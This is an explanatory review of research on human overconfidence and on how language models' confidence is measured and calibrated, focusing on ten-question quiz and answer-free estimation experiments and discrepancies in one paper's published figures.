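# Research on human overconfidence and the confidence of language models

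## What overconfidence is, how it is measured, and why people show it

Overconfidence is having more confidence than one's knowledge or performance warrants. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with quizzes, because quiz answers can be marked right or wrong. In a 1977 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Over many such questions, the probabilities people gave were generally higher than the share of questions they answered correctly. Scholars have since used overconfidence to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles.

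Since about 2022, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. People turn to these programs for advice, and a figure such as "90% sure" helps them only if the program is right about nine times in ten when it writes that. Steyvers and Peters (2025) observe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that when people express their confidence, a group can pool its knowledge and decide whom to trust on what. Researchers compare models with people to learn whether models show the patterns that psychologists have described, and whether knowing those patterns helps to reduce models' overconfidence. For both questions, they need to specify which pattern they mean, because psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for several.

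### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three forms of overconfidence. Overestimation is believing that one performed better than one did, as when a student who got three of ten questions right thinks she got five. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher than one does, as when a student thinks she had the best score in her class but half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer or estimate is right. Researchers typically test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a true figure, such as the length of the Nile. People's 90% ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

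People can be overprecise about having done badly as well as about having done well. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, but twenty of them scored above five, the students as a group are too sure that they did badly.

About 64% of the empirical studies of overconfidence that Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement. Roughly 74% of the overestimation studies used the absinthe method, which measures item confidence, meaning confidence in a single answer. Moore and Healy argue that this method cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur also expects too good a result on that question, so they cannot show one error without the other. An overall estimate, meaning an estimate of how many answers in a set are right, separates the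 two. A student can be quite certain of having scored six when the real score is higher or lower, or can expect six on average while allowing for anything from three to nine.

Moore and Healy also point out that people are often underconfident. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their own results yet believe they did better than others. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their results yet believe they did worse than others. For example, most people rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Researchers who wanted to show overestimation had mostly used difficult trivia, while those who wanted to show overplacement had mostly asked about driving or getting along with people, so their findings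 rarely conflicted. Overprecision is the exception, because although its size varies with the way researchers ask, Moore and Healy found no method that turned it into underprecision.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If confidence is well calibrated, answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Resolution is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A student who gets 65% of a test right and writes "65%" beside every answer has perfect calibration and no resolution. A student who writes "100%" beside each right answer and "95%" beside each wrong one has perfect resolution, but poor calibration if many of her answers are wrong. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) calls calibration "absolute accuracy" and resolution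 "relative accuracy". Steyvers and Peters call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.

The simplest measure of miscalibration is signed overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Computer scientists more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

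ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

In a hypothetical set of twenty answers, ten are given with 90% confidence, and seven of those are right. The other ten are given with 60% confidence, and six are right. Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%, so signed overconfidence is 10 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 10 points.

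The two figures agree here because confidence is not below accuracy in any bin. If eight of the answers at 60% had been right, accuracy would rise to 75%, signed overconfidence would fall to zero, and the ECE would double to 20 points. Confidence would be 20 points too high in one bin and 20 too low in the other, and these errors cancel in the signed measure but not in the ECE. The ECE alone therefore shows that confidence is miscalibrated, but not in which direction. For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They also put answers at exactly 100% in a separate bin to identify claims of absolute certainty.

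The usual measure of resolution is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The first version of the example has thirteen right and seven wrong answers, which make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the lower in 18. The other 45 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 50.5/91, or about 0.55, barely better than guessing. For comparison, Steyvers and Peters show an AUROC of 0.778 and an ECE of 0.115 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on multiple-choice questions.

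Steyvers and Peters warn that AUROC varies with accuracy on the task itself, so a judge who merely knows more can appear to have better insight. This matters for any comparison of people with machines, or of weak machines with strong ones. Meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, corrects for this, but few studies of language models use it. Steyvers and Peters add that miscalibration is not always a mistake. When a confident error does far more harm than a hesitant one, it can be better to understate one's confidence.

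### A prior, a noisy signal, and other people

Moore and Healy offer a simple explanation for the contradictory pattern. Before a quiz, people have some expectation of how they will do. Afterward they have a rough sense of how they did, and their estimate falls between that and their expectation. They know even less about how other people did, so their estimate for others stays closer to the original expectation.

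In the model a person's score X is the sum of two parts, X = S + L. S stands for how easy the quiz is for everyone, and L for this person's own luck or skill. The person expects S to be around m, with variance vS, and L to be around zero, with variance vL. The feeling after the quiz is a signal Y = X + E, where E is random error with variance vE. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives the best estimates after a signal y:

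own score = (1 − a) × m + a × y, with a = (vS + vL) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

another person's score = (1 − b) × m + b × y, with b = vS ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

The weight b is smaller than a because one's own luck or skill carries no information about anyone else's. Only the part of the signal that reflects the ease of the quiz carries over. (The published article gives the prior expectation a weight with vL + vE in the numerator for one's own score. That is the right weight for other people's scores; for one's own, the assumptions yield vE alone.)

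Let the prior expectation be 5 out of 10, and let the three variances stand in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. Then a is 0.8 and b is 0.5. On average the signal equals the true score, and if the quiz is as easy or as hard for everyone else, the results are these:

| True score | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 | underestimation, overplacement |
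| 5 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 2 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 | overestimation, underplacement |

Nobody in this table reasons badly. A person with an unusually good feeling about a test is right to suspect that some of it is error, and their estimate looks biased only to a researcher who already knows the true score. Moore and Healy do not think that people are perfect Bayesians, and their predictions require only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced.

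To test the idea they had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take eighteen ten-question quizzes, on six topics at three levels of difficulty. Before each quiz and again after it, the students spread probabilities over the eleven possible scores, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter account of the same experiment, give the averages:

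| Quiz | Own score expected beforehand | Actual score | Own score estimated afterward | Other's score estimated afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.30 | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 5.63 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

All four predicted errors appeared. We can also calculate from these averages how much weight the students in effect gave to the evidence. On hard quizzes, their estimates moved 84% of the way from their expectation to the true score for themselves and 54% for the other person, close to the weights in the worked example. On easy quizzes, they moved 94% and 84% of the way. The weights therefore varied with difficulty, whereas the simple model treats them as constant. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information on easy quizzes. For example, anyone who knows the capital of the United States knows that they know it, and can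 guess that others do too.

The model also implies that learning one's exact score should eliminate underestimation but not overplacement, and might even widen the gap between one's own score and one's estimate of others' scores. With the variances above, someone who knows she scored 2 estimates that others scored about 3.1, a wider gap than before she knew her score. On hard quizzes, the students' average gap also grew, from 1.45 to 1.64 points, after they marked their own answers, but on easy quizzes it hardly changed.

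Some of the overestimation on the hard quizzes may come from the floor of the scale rather than from a pull toward a prior expectation. The average score was 0.71, so a student who was unsure could err almost only upward. The estimates of other people's scores are harder to explain this way, because they were much further above the floor.

The students' errors did not get smaller over eighteen rounds with full feedback, which is consistent with the idea that they were already using their information about as well as they could. They were also overprecise throughout. The score ranges in which they had about 90% confidence contained the true score 73% of the time overall, with 55% before the quiz, when they knew least, and about 85% after it. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their model does not explain this overprecision.

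The equations apply to any system, human or not, that forms an expectation and corrects it with an imperfect signal. Such a system should underestimate itself on easy tasks and overestimate itself on hard ones. The size of these errors depends on the signal. If a language model had almost no information about how well it had done, a would be close to zero. The model would then give nearly the same estimate for easy and hard tests, and its errors at both ends would be much larger than the students'. Misplacement relative to others depends on knowing more about oneself than about them. Steyvers and Peters mention some evidence that models predict their own behavior better than they predict another model's, but it is unclear how far this extends to test scores.

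### Noise in the judgments

Random error can produce some of these patterns even without a prior expectation. Studies that sorted judgments by the objective probability of the event had found people too cautious, while studies that sorted them by the probability people stated had found people too confident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that the same data can produce both results if people's true judgments are sound but random error disturbs the numbers they report.

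Random mistakes in reporting confidence can look like overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how a researcher groups the answers. For example, a judge answers 200 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the other half. The judge knows each chance exactly but writes down the wrong one of the two figures for a fifth of the questions in each half. Of the 100 answers marked 90%, 80 had a 90% chance of being right and 20 had only a 60% chance. A researcher who groups the answers by mark therefore finds that 84% of these are correct, which looks like overconfidence. A researcher who groups the questions by their real chance finds an average mark of 84% on those with a 90% chance, which looks like underconfidence, and an average mark of 66% on those with a 60% chance.

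This last way of sorting produces what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence changes less than accuracy does as tasks get harder or easier.

Random error of this kind cannot explain why people are too sure on average. In the example, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, because the noise changes how confidence relates to accuracy without raising confidence overall. When average confidence exceeds accuracy, something else must contribute. This could be a further bias or a set of questions weighted toward hard ones.

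Some psychologists trace overconfidence to the wish to think well of oneself. The noise account predicts that the hard-easy effect should appear even in a program without that wish, if the program's confidence is a noisy signal of its accuracy, as it is in people. Michael and colleagues point out that one might instead hope such a program would be better calibrated. Finding the effect in language models would support the view that noise is enough to cause it, but would not show that people lack the motive.

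### The unskilled and the unaware

The accounts so far compare easy tests with hard ones, but the best-known finding in the field compares people who took the same test. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell students tests of humor, logic and grammar and asked them to guess how they ranked among their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they need to notice their mistakes. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as noticing an ungrammatical one. They thought the best students underestimated their rank because they assumed that everyone else had found the test as manageable as they had. After grading five classmates'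 tests, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the weakest students did not lower theirs.

If self-assessment correlates imperfectly with performance, people with extreme scores will on average give less extreme estimates. Kruger and Dunning conceded that this regression effect "virtually guarantees" that the worst performers overestimate themselves. But they argued that regression alone should produce errors of equal size at the top and the bottom, and the errors at the bottom were several times larger.

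The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper) explained the asymmetry in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) by combining regression with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. In Kruger and Dunning's humor test, students on average put themselves at the 66th percentile. Suppose that everyone starts from 66 and moves up or down by a fifth of a point for each point their true rank is above or below 50. A student at the 12th percentile then guesses 58, which is what the bottom quarter did guess, and one at the 88th guesses 74. The errors are 46 points at the bottom and 14 at the top, even though the calculation doesn't include skill at self-assessment. In their replication, Krueger and Mueller found no evidence that the variables they tested, such as insight into one's own answers, explained the link between poor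 performance and inflated estimates. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency, the asymmetry disappeared.

The regression objection applies less to Kruger and Dunning's best evidence than to their famous graph. They gave 140 students ten logic problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule, then gave a random half of them a short lesson in solving such problems. Before the lesson, the weakest students in that half thought they had solved 5.3 problems; afterward they thought they had solved 1.0. Among equally weak students who spent the ten minutes on something else, the average estimate rose from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression cannot produce such a difference. But the lesson in effect gave students the answers to that particular test, so the result shows that competence lets people see their errors, but not how much of the original 50-point gap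 comes from a lack of competence.

If the double burden applies to language models, a model that is weak in a field should be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones there, and making it better at the field should improve its judgment of itself. Both this account and Krueger and Mueller's imply that the weakest models will overestimate themselves most. A chart of overconfidence against accuracy across a dozen models therefore cannot show which account is right, even if it closely resembles the 1999 graph. Deciding between them would require measuring resolution, with a correction for accuracy, or testing the same model before and after it has learned the subject.

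### What confidence draws on

None of these accounts explains where the signal comes from. Asher Koriat, an Israeli psychologist, holds that people infer their confidence from cues rather than reading it directly from memory. Cash and colleagues describe his three kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are features of the task, such as some kinds of words being harder to memorize than others. Extrinsic cues are features of the circumstances, such as a word being at the end of a list, where people recall words better. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of doing the task, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how uneasy it felt.

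Cash and colleagues argue that a chatbot almost certainly has access to intrinsic cues, because its training text is full of evidence about which kinds of question are difficult. They think it may also be able to respond to extrinsic cues, such as an instruction to take its time, but they rule out mnemonic cues because it has no feelings of ease or effort. If so, its confidence should vary with the type of question but be a poor guide to which questions of the same type it got wrong. Lacking mnemonic cues should also hurt it most in tasks where people rely on them, such as recalling a fact, and less in forecasting, where there is no answer to recall.

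The claim that models lack mnemonic cues is debatable, because it treats the cues as feelings when only the information they carry may matter. Koriat has also proposed that a person's certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers they generate while thinking. Steyvers and Peters note that computer scientists independently arrived at almost the same procedure for models, which is to ask a question several times and count how often the answers agree. A model therefore contains information that could serve in place of the feeling that an answer came easily, but it is uncertain whether this information affects how sure the model says it is.

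### One answer or the whole set

Research comparing people's confidence in individual answers with their estimates of how many they got right began as a challenge to the idea that people are overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people answer a question such as which of two cities is larger by using cues that usually work, such as which city is more famous, and that their confidence reflects how often the cue has worked in their experience. This confidence can be reasonable and still look excessive if the experimenter has picked questions on which the cue misleads, which quiz writers tend to favor. The theory implies that overconfidence should disappear when questions are drawn at random from a familiar class.

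It also implies what Gigerenzer and colleagues named the confidence-frequency effect, a systematic difference between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many answers they got right. They found this effect in two experiments, in which people whose confidence in single answers was too high did not overestimate how many questions they had answered correctly. Gigerenzer (1991) concluded more broadly in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that many supposed errors of this sort break no law of probability, because probability theory distinguishes a single case from a relative frequency.

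That conclusion goes too far, because someone who gives each of ten answers an 80% chance of being right should expect eight right answers, whether or not the answers are independent. If they then estimate six, they hold inconsistent beliefs, even if they think of the two as answers to different questions. Moore and Healy explain the effect more simply, saying that confidence in individual items contains overprecision and the overall estimate largely does not. They also say that random sampling reduces overconfidence because it brings in easy questions, on which people tend to be underconfident. Some overconfidence remains even with random sampling.

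Gigerenzer's theory leads to two expectations about language models. First, overconfidence on test sets may result as much from the choice of questions as from the model, because test sets are not random samples of the questions users ask, and many are designed to be as difficult as possible. Second, asking a model how many of ten questions it got right might give a lower and more accurate figure than averaging its confidence in the ten answers. There is less reason to rely on the second expectation. In the theory, the two judgments differ because people draw on different experience for each, especially their record on similar tests, and a language model may have no such record.

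### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in three ways, whereas with a person they can only ask. Researchers who use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same model.

The most direct measure is stated confidence, a probability or score that the model writes in its reply when asked how sure it is. The wording of the request varies. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions. The first asked for an answer and a confidence, the second asked for several best guesses with a probability for each, and the third, modeled on Moore and Healy's quizzes, asked the model to answer ten questions and estimate how many it got right. Michael and colleagues had models assign a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the probabilities when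 they did not add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues note from earlier work that models given a plain request tend to state a confidence between 80% and 100%, almost regardless of the question.

Token probability can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step its output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probability of the letter the model chose as its confidence. On an open question, the model first answers and is then asked whether its answer is true or false, and the probability of the token "true" serves as the confidence. Both methods require access to the output layer, which companies that sell their models over the internet do not always grant.

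The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure confidence by how much the replies agree. This needs no special access to the model, but it multiplies the computation required. It also fails when a model has learned a popular error, because the model will repeat the error every time and be rated as certain.

A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on how its confidence is obtained. Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, on expert-level physics questions. Its accuracy stayed between 35% and 38% whichever way they asked, but its expected calibration error was 47 points when it simply stated its confidence, 26 when it listed several guesses with probabilities, about 26 when they used token probability, and 56 when they combined three sampled answers with their stated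 confidence.

According to Steyvers and Peters, a model's token probabilities have generally tracked its accuracy from question to question more closely than its stated confidence has. So the output layer can contain information about likely errors that is missing from the model's written statements. Experiments that extend human findings to models rely mainly on stated confidence, because it is the only one of the two measures that chatbot users see and the closest equivalent to what psychologists have always asked people for.

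## Ten-question quizzes: estimating a score without answering

Moore and Healy's students expected about five right answers before every quiz, but afterward their estimates ranged from 1.5 on hard quizzes to 8.6 on easy ones. Xu and colleagues adapted the quizzes to find out whether language models' estimates vary with difficulty in the same way. They tested three models from the first half of 2024: Llama-3-70B from Meta, Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They also tried to correct the models' estimates by asking how many of ten questions a model could answer correctly, without having it answer them. They call this answer-free confidence estimation, or AFCE, and report that it makes models less overconfident, especially on hard questions.

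### The questions and the six ways of asking

The researchers could not get the original trivia questions, so they used multiple-choice science questions from two public test sets. MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, supplied high school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPQA, written by people who have or are working toward a PhD, supplied expert questions in the same subjects. The researchers divided each of the nine resulting sets into ten-question quizzes. Some sets were very small. The paper lists 100 expert biology questions, but every accuracy for that set is a multiple of one seventieth, which suggests only seven quizzes, or 70 questions.

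They compared AFCE with five established methods:

| Method | What the model does | Unit judged | Answers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | "Read the question, provide your answer, and report your confidence in this answer" | one question | yes |
| Several guesses | gives "your K best guesses and the probability that each option is correct" | one question | yes |
| Sampling | answers three times; agreement and stated confidence are combined | one question | yes |
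| Token probability | answers; the probability of the first token is the confidence | one question | yes |
| Quiz | "Answer the following 10 questions and estimate how many were answered correctly" | ten questions | yes |
| AFCE | "Read the questions and estimate how many you can answer correctly" | ten questions | no |

AFCE collects the answers with a separate prompt that asks for option letters and no explanation. An estimate of seven out of ten counts as 70% confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) compares that confidence with the share of the ten questions the model got right. The results include token probabilities only for Llama.

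The test may have been unfair to the sampling method. Xu and colleagues report setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. If they did this for the sampling method too, the three answers would have been nearly identical and their agreement would have meant little.

The models' quizzes also differed from the human ones in ways that affect the comparison. The models estimated their score as a single whole number instead of spreading probabilities over the possible scores. The students averaged 0.71 out of ten on the hard quizzes, but the models' questions had four options each, so blind guessing would average 2.5 and no quiz had an expected score close to zero. Claude's accuracy on expert physics was between 24% and 32% depending on the method, about what guessing would produce.

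### How far the estimates followed difficulty

With the plain request, confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. The paper does not give the three main models' average confidence under this method, but adding the ECE to the accuracy approximates it well when nearly all the error is overconfidence. By this calculation, Llama's confidence was about 81% on expert chemistry, where it got 31% right, and about 90% on college biology, where it got 90% right. Claude and GPT-4o also stayed around 84% on their worst sets.

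For GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues do give the average estimates for the quiz and for AFCE. All figures are percentages:

| Questions | Correct, quiz | Estimate after answering | Correct, AFCE | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 95.0 | 97.1 | 95.0 | 97.1 |
| High school biology | 94.8 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| High school chemistry | 80.5 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| High school physics | 74.0 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
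| College physics | 70.0 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
| Expert biology | 58.6 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| College chemistry | 58.0 | 82.0 | 57.0 | 78.0 |
| Expert physics | 40.6 | 70.6 | 41.1 | 57.8 |
| Expert chemistry | 38.9 | 69.4 | 37.8 | 51.1 |

In straight-line fits to these averages, GPT-4o's estimate rises by 0.51 points for each additional point of accuracy in the quiz and by 0.78 points with AFCE. The slope would be 1 if estimates rose as fast as accuracy. A line through the three averages that Moore and Healy report for their students has a slope of 0.87. GPT-4o therefore responded to difficulty less than people did, as Xu and colleagues conclude.

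The claim that AFCE makes the model more human-like is weaker. The students gave those estimates after taking the quiz, so they should be compared with the quiz method, whose slope of 0.51 is well below the students'. The human experiment had no counterpart to AFCE, since the students made their earlier forecasts without seeing the questions.

Xu and colleagues describe the curves for Llama and Claude as relatively flat. This is true of the plain request but less so of AFCE, where both models' estimates varied with the questions when they didn't have to answer them. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the published ECEs limit what the unreported average confidence could have been. Claude's average AFCE estimate must have been at most 43% on expert physics and at least 77% on high school biology, a difference of at least 34 points, while its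 accuracy differed by 62 points. By the same calculation, Llama's estimates differed by at least 27 points, while its accuracy differed by 54.

The paper also states that models, like people, are underconfident on easy tasks. Llama and Claude did underestimate themselves on some easy quizzes with AFCE, but GPT-4o's average estimate was above its accuracy on all nine sets with both methods. On college biology, Llama got 90% right and had an ECE of 17.1 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 10 of those points, because confidence cannot go above 100%, so at least 7 must come from underestimation.

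An earlier workshop version from 2024, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models overestimated themselves on hard tasks and underestimated themselves on easy ones, while small models were overconfident throughout. The appendix of the 2025 version is consistent with the finding on small models. With AFCE, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B overestimated their accuracy on average on every set.

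But the difference may have less to do with how models of different sizes judge themselves than with how many questions they find easy. Llama-3-8B answered at most 74% correctly on any set in the AFCE condition, so if it always estimated 80%, it would be too high on every set. Llama-3.2-90B, a larger model in the same appendix, had an average estimate of 80% or very close to it on eight of the nine sets. That was too low for college biology, where it got 95% right, and far too high for expert chemistry, where it got 33% right. A model that nearly always answers "eight" will show the human pattern if some of its scores are above eight and others below, even though its estimate contains almost no information about the quiz.

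### Where AFCE helped and where it did harm

AFCE did best on expert questions, where it had a lower ECE than any other method for all three models and all three subjects. On expert physics, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 43.4 points with the plain request to 21.1 with AFCE, Llama's from 47.0 to 16.7, and Claude's from 55.6 to 16.7.

AFCE often made calibration worse on questions that were easy for the models. Llama's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 points to 17.1, and Claude's from 4.2 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 4.0 to 3.6. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AFCE may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. This limits its use as a correction, because someone who needs a confidence figure usually does not know in advance whether the questions will be easy for the model. School level is a poor guide to difficulty, since Llama got 90% of college biology right but only about 60%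 of high school physics.

AFCE's advantage on expert questions also did not extend to every model in the appendix. For Llama-3.2-90B, AFCE had an ECE of 35.7 on expert biology, against 30.3 for the plain request and 18.1 for several guesses. When ECE is measured separately on each set, a low value can also be a coincidence. The same model's almost constant estimate of "eight out of ten" gave an ECE of only 5 points on high school chemistry because the model happened to get 75% right.

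AFCE also gives only one number for ten questions, so a user cannot tell from it which answers to doubt. Xu and colleagues do not report AUROC or any other measure of resolution, so their results do not show whether AFCE gives higher estimates for quizzes a model does well on than for quizzes of the same type it does badly on.

They used GPT-4o to test whether the result depended on the order of the questions or the size of the group. Shuffling the questions made almost no difference. They also reported no substantial difference with groups of five, although the average ECE across the nine sets rose from 13.2 to 17.2 points for AFCE and from 17.9 to 23.5 for the quiz. One possible reason is that an estimate out of five can only change in steps of 20 points. On college physics, the average AFCE estimate rose from 88% to 96%, which means that GPT-4o nearly always answered "five". AFCE still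 did better than the quiz with groups of five, so leaving out the answers continued to help.

### Errors in the published figures

The paper's best-known result is that AFCE reduced GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with the plain request, but the published table does not support this. The last column gives each method's average over the nine sets, and the averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped. For example, GPT-4o's nine errors with the plain request add up to 208.4, an average of 23.2, but the column lists 33.2 for GPT-4o and 23.2 for Claude. The same swap appears for all five methods that the two models share, and it is also in the conference proceedings version.

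The 58.4% reduction is therefore Claude's. GPT-4o's errors fell by 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2. The correction is larger for the comparison with the quiz, where the paper reports a reduction of 63.8% but GPT-4o's rows show 26%. Compared with several guesses, AFCE reduced GPT-4o's errors by 39%, more than the 15.3% the paper reports.

These are the averages recalculated from the errors on each set, including the four models in the appendix:

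| Model | Plain request | Several guesses | Quiz | AFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 16.3 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 25.8 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.9 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 39.4 | 29.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.3 | 39.2 | 53.9 | 30.8 |

Another error affects the test on questions without answer options. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions. On the easier set, NaturalQuestions, it got 74% right and all three methods were well calibrated. On SimpleQA, it got 36% right in the quiz but estimated 78%. With AFCE, its score was the same and its average estimate fell to 25%. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for AFCE, although that estimate is 11 points below the score.

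These three figures can't all be right, because the gap between 36% and 25% is 11 points and the ECE must be at least that large. If the average estimate is right, AFCE still did far better than the quiz, which had an ECE of 42 points. But it would also have made GPT-4o underconfident on a hard test, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

### Separating the group of ten from the missing answers

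In AFCE, unlike in the plain request, the model judges ten questions together instead of one, and it does not answer them. Comparing the two methods therefore cannot show which change reduced the error. The quiz method can separate the effects of the two changes, because the model judges ten questions together but does answer them.

Moving from single questions to the quiz lowered GPT-4o's average ECE by 5.3 points, and leaving out the answers lowered it by another 4.6, so each change accounted for about half of the improvement. For Llama, the reductions were 2.3 and 10.2 points. Claude's average ECE was 5.5 points higher in the quiz than with the plain request, then fell by 24.9 points when it did not answer.

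Mixtral's quiz result should not count here. It got 25% of high school biology questions right in the quiz, compared with 83% with the plain request, so it probably could not handle the quiz format.

The comparison also tests whether models show an effect that Gigerenzer and his colleagues found in people, who gave lower estimates for a whole set than their confidence in single answers implied. Xu and colleagues report both figures for the four models in their appendix, averaged here over the nine sets. The two figures were equal for Llama-3-8B (83.0%) and for Llama-3.2-90B (87.8%), so neither model showed the effect. Gemma and Mixtral showed only a trace of it, with overall estimates 2.5 and 3 points below their item confidence. Leaving out the answers lowered the four models' estimates by a further 5 to 12 points.

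Even the quiz is an imperfect control, because its prompt is worded differently from the AFCE prompt. The quiz prompt is about how many questions "were answered correctly", which refers to work already done, while the AFCE prompt is about how many "you can answer correctly", which refers to ability. Models can be sensitive to such differences, so a researcher would have to use the same wording in both conditions to isolate the effect of the answers.

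### Why answering might raise an estimate

A judge who reasons well can become more or less sure of a particular question by working on it. But answering should not make that judge more confident on average. If it predictably did, the judge could have raised the estimate beforehand. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after they reason, expresses the two quantities as probabilities:

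confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

If a model's estimates followed the rules of probability, its estimate without answering would equal the average of its estimates after answering, taken over all the reasoning and answers it might produce. On expert physics, GPT-4o's average estimate was 57.8% without answering and 70.6% after answering, while its accuracy was about 41% in both cases. The extra 13 points are therefore a bias, although the estimate without answering was also too high.

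Xu and colleagues suggest that producing factual answers dominates the model's processing, so it falls back on a typical confidence regardless of difficulty. They think the model can focus fully on its confidence when the tasks are separate, and that skipping the answers may also prevent overthinking. They did not test either idea and say the mechanism remains unclear.

Their own results raise doubts about this explanation. The several-guesses method requires the model to produce even more answers, yet it lowered Claude's average ECE from 33.2 points to 16.3, most of the reduction that AFCE achieved. Answering therefore does not force a model back to its usual confidence. Overthinking is also an unlikely cause in models that answer without first writing a long chain of reasoning, particularly if they reply with a single letter.

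Alternatively, models may favor an answer because it is their own, a bias that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports. A model that has just given ten answers would then rate them too highly, and AFCE would help because the model would have no answers of its own to favor. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, propose almost the reverse, that models are overconfident mainly because they fail to take the answer into account and so state much the same confidence whichever answer they have given.

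These two accounts can both be true if having an answer raises confidence by a similar amount whatever the answer is. In that case, removing the answers should lower the estimates by a similar amount on all questions. GPT-4o's estimates fell by 7 to 18 points on the three expert sets and by 4 points or less on the other six. High confidence on the easiest sets left little room for a change, but this does not explain the results for high school and college physics, where the estimates were around 88% in both conditions. Some additional factor must make the answers matter more on expert questions. Researchers could narrow it down by showing a model ten answers and varying only whether they are presented as its own.

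### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between the quiz and AFCE on newer models. Several studies have tested having the model judge a single question without having answered it, a combination that Xu and colleagues left out.

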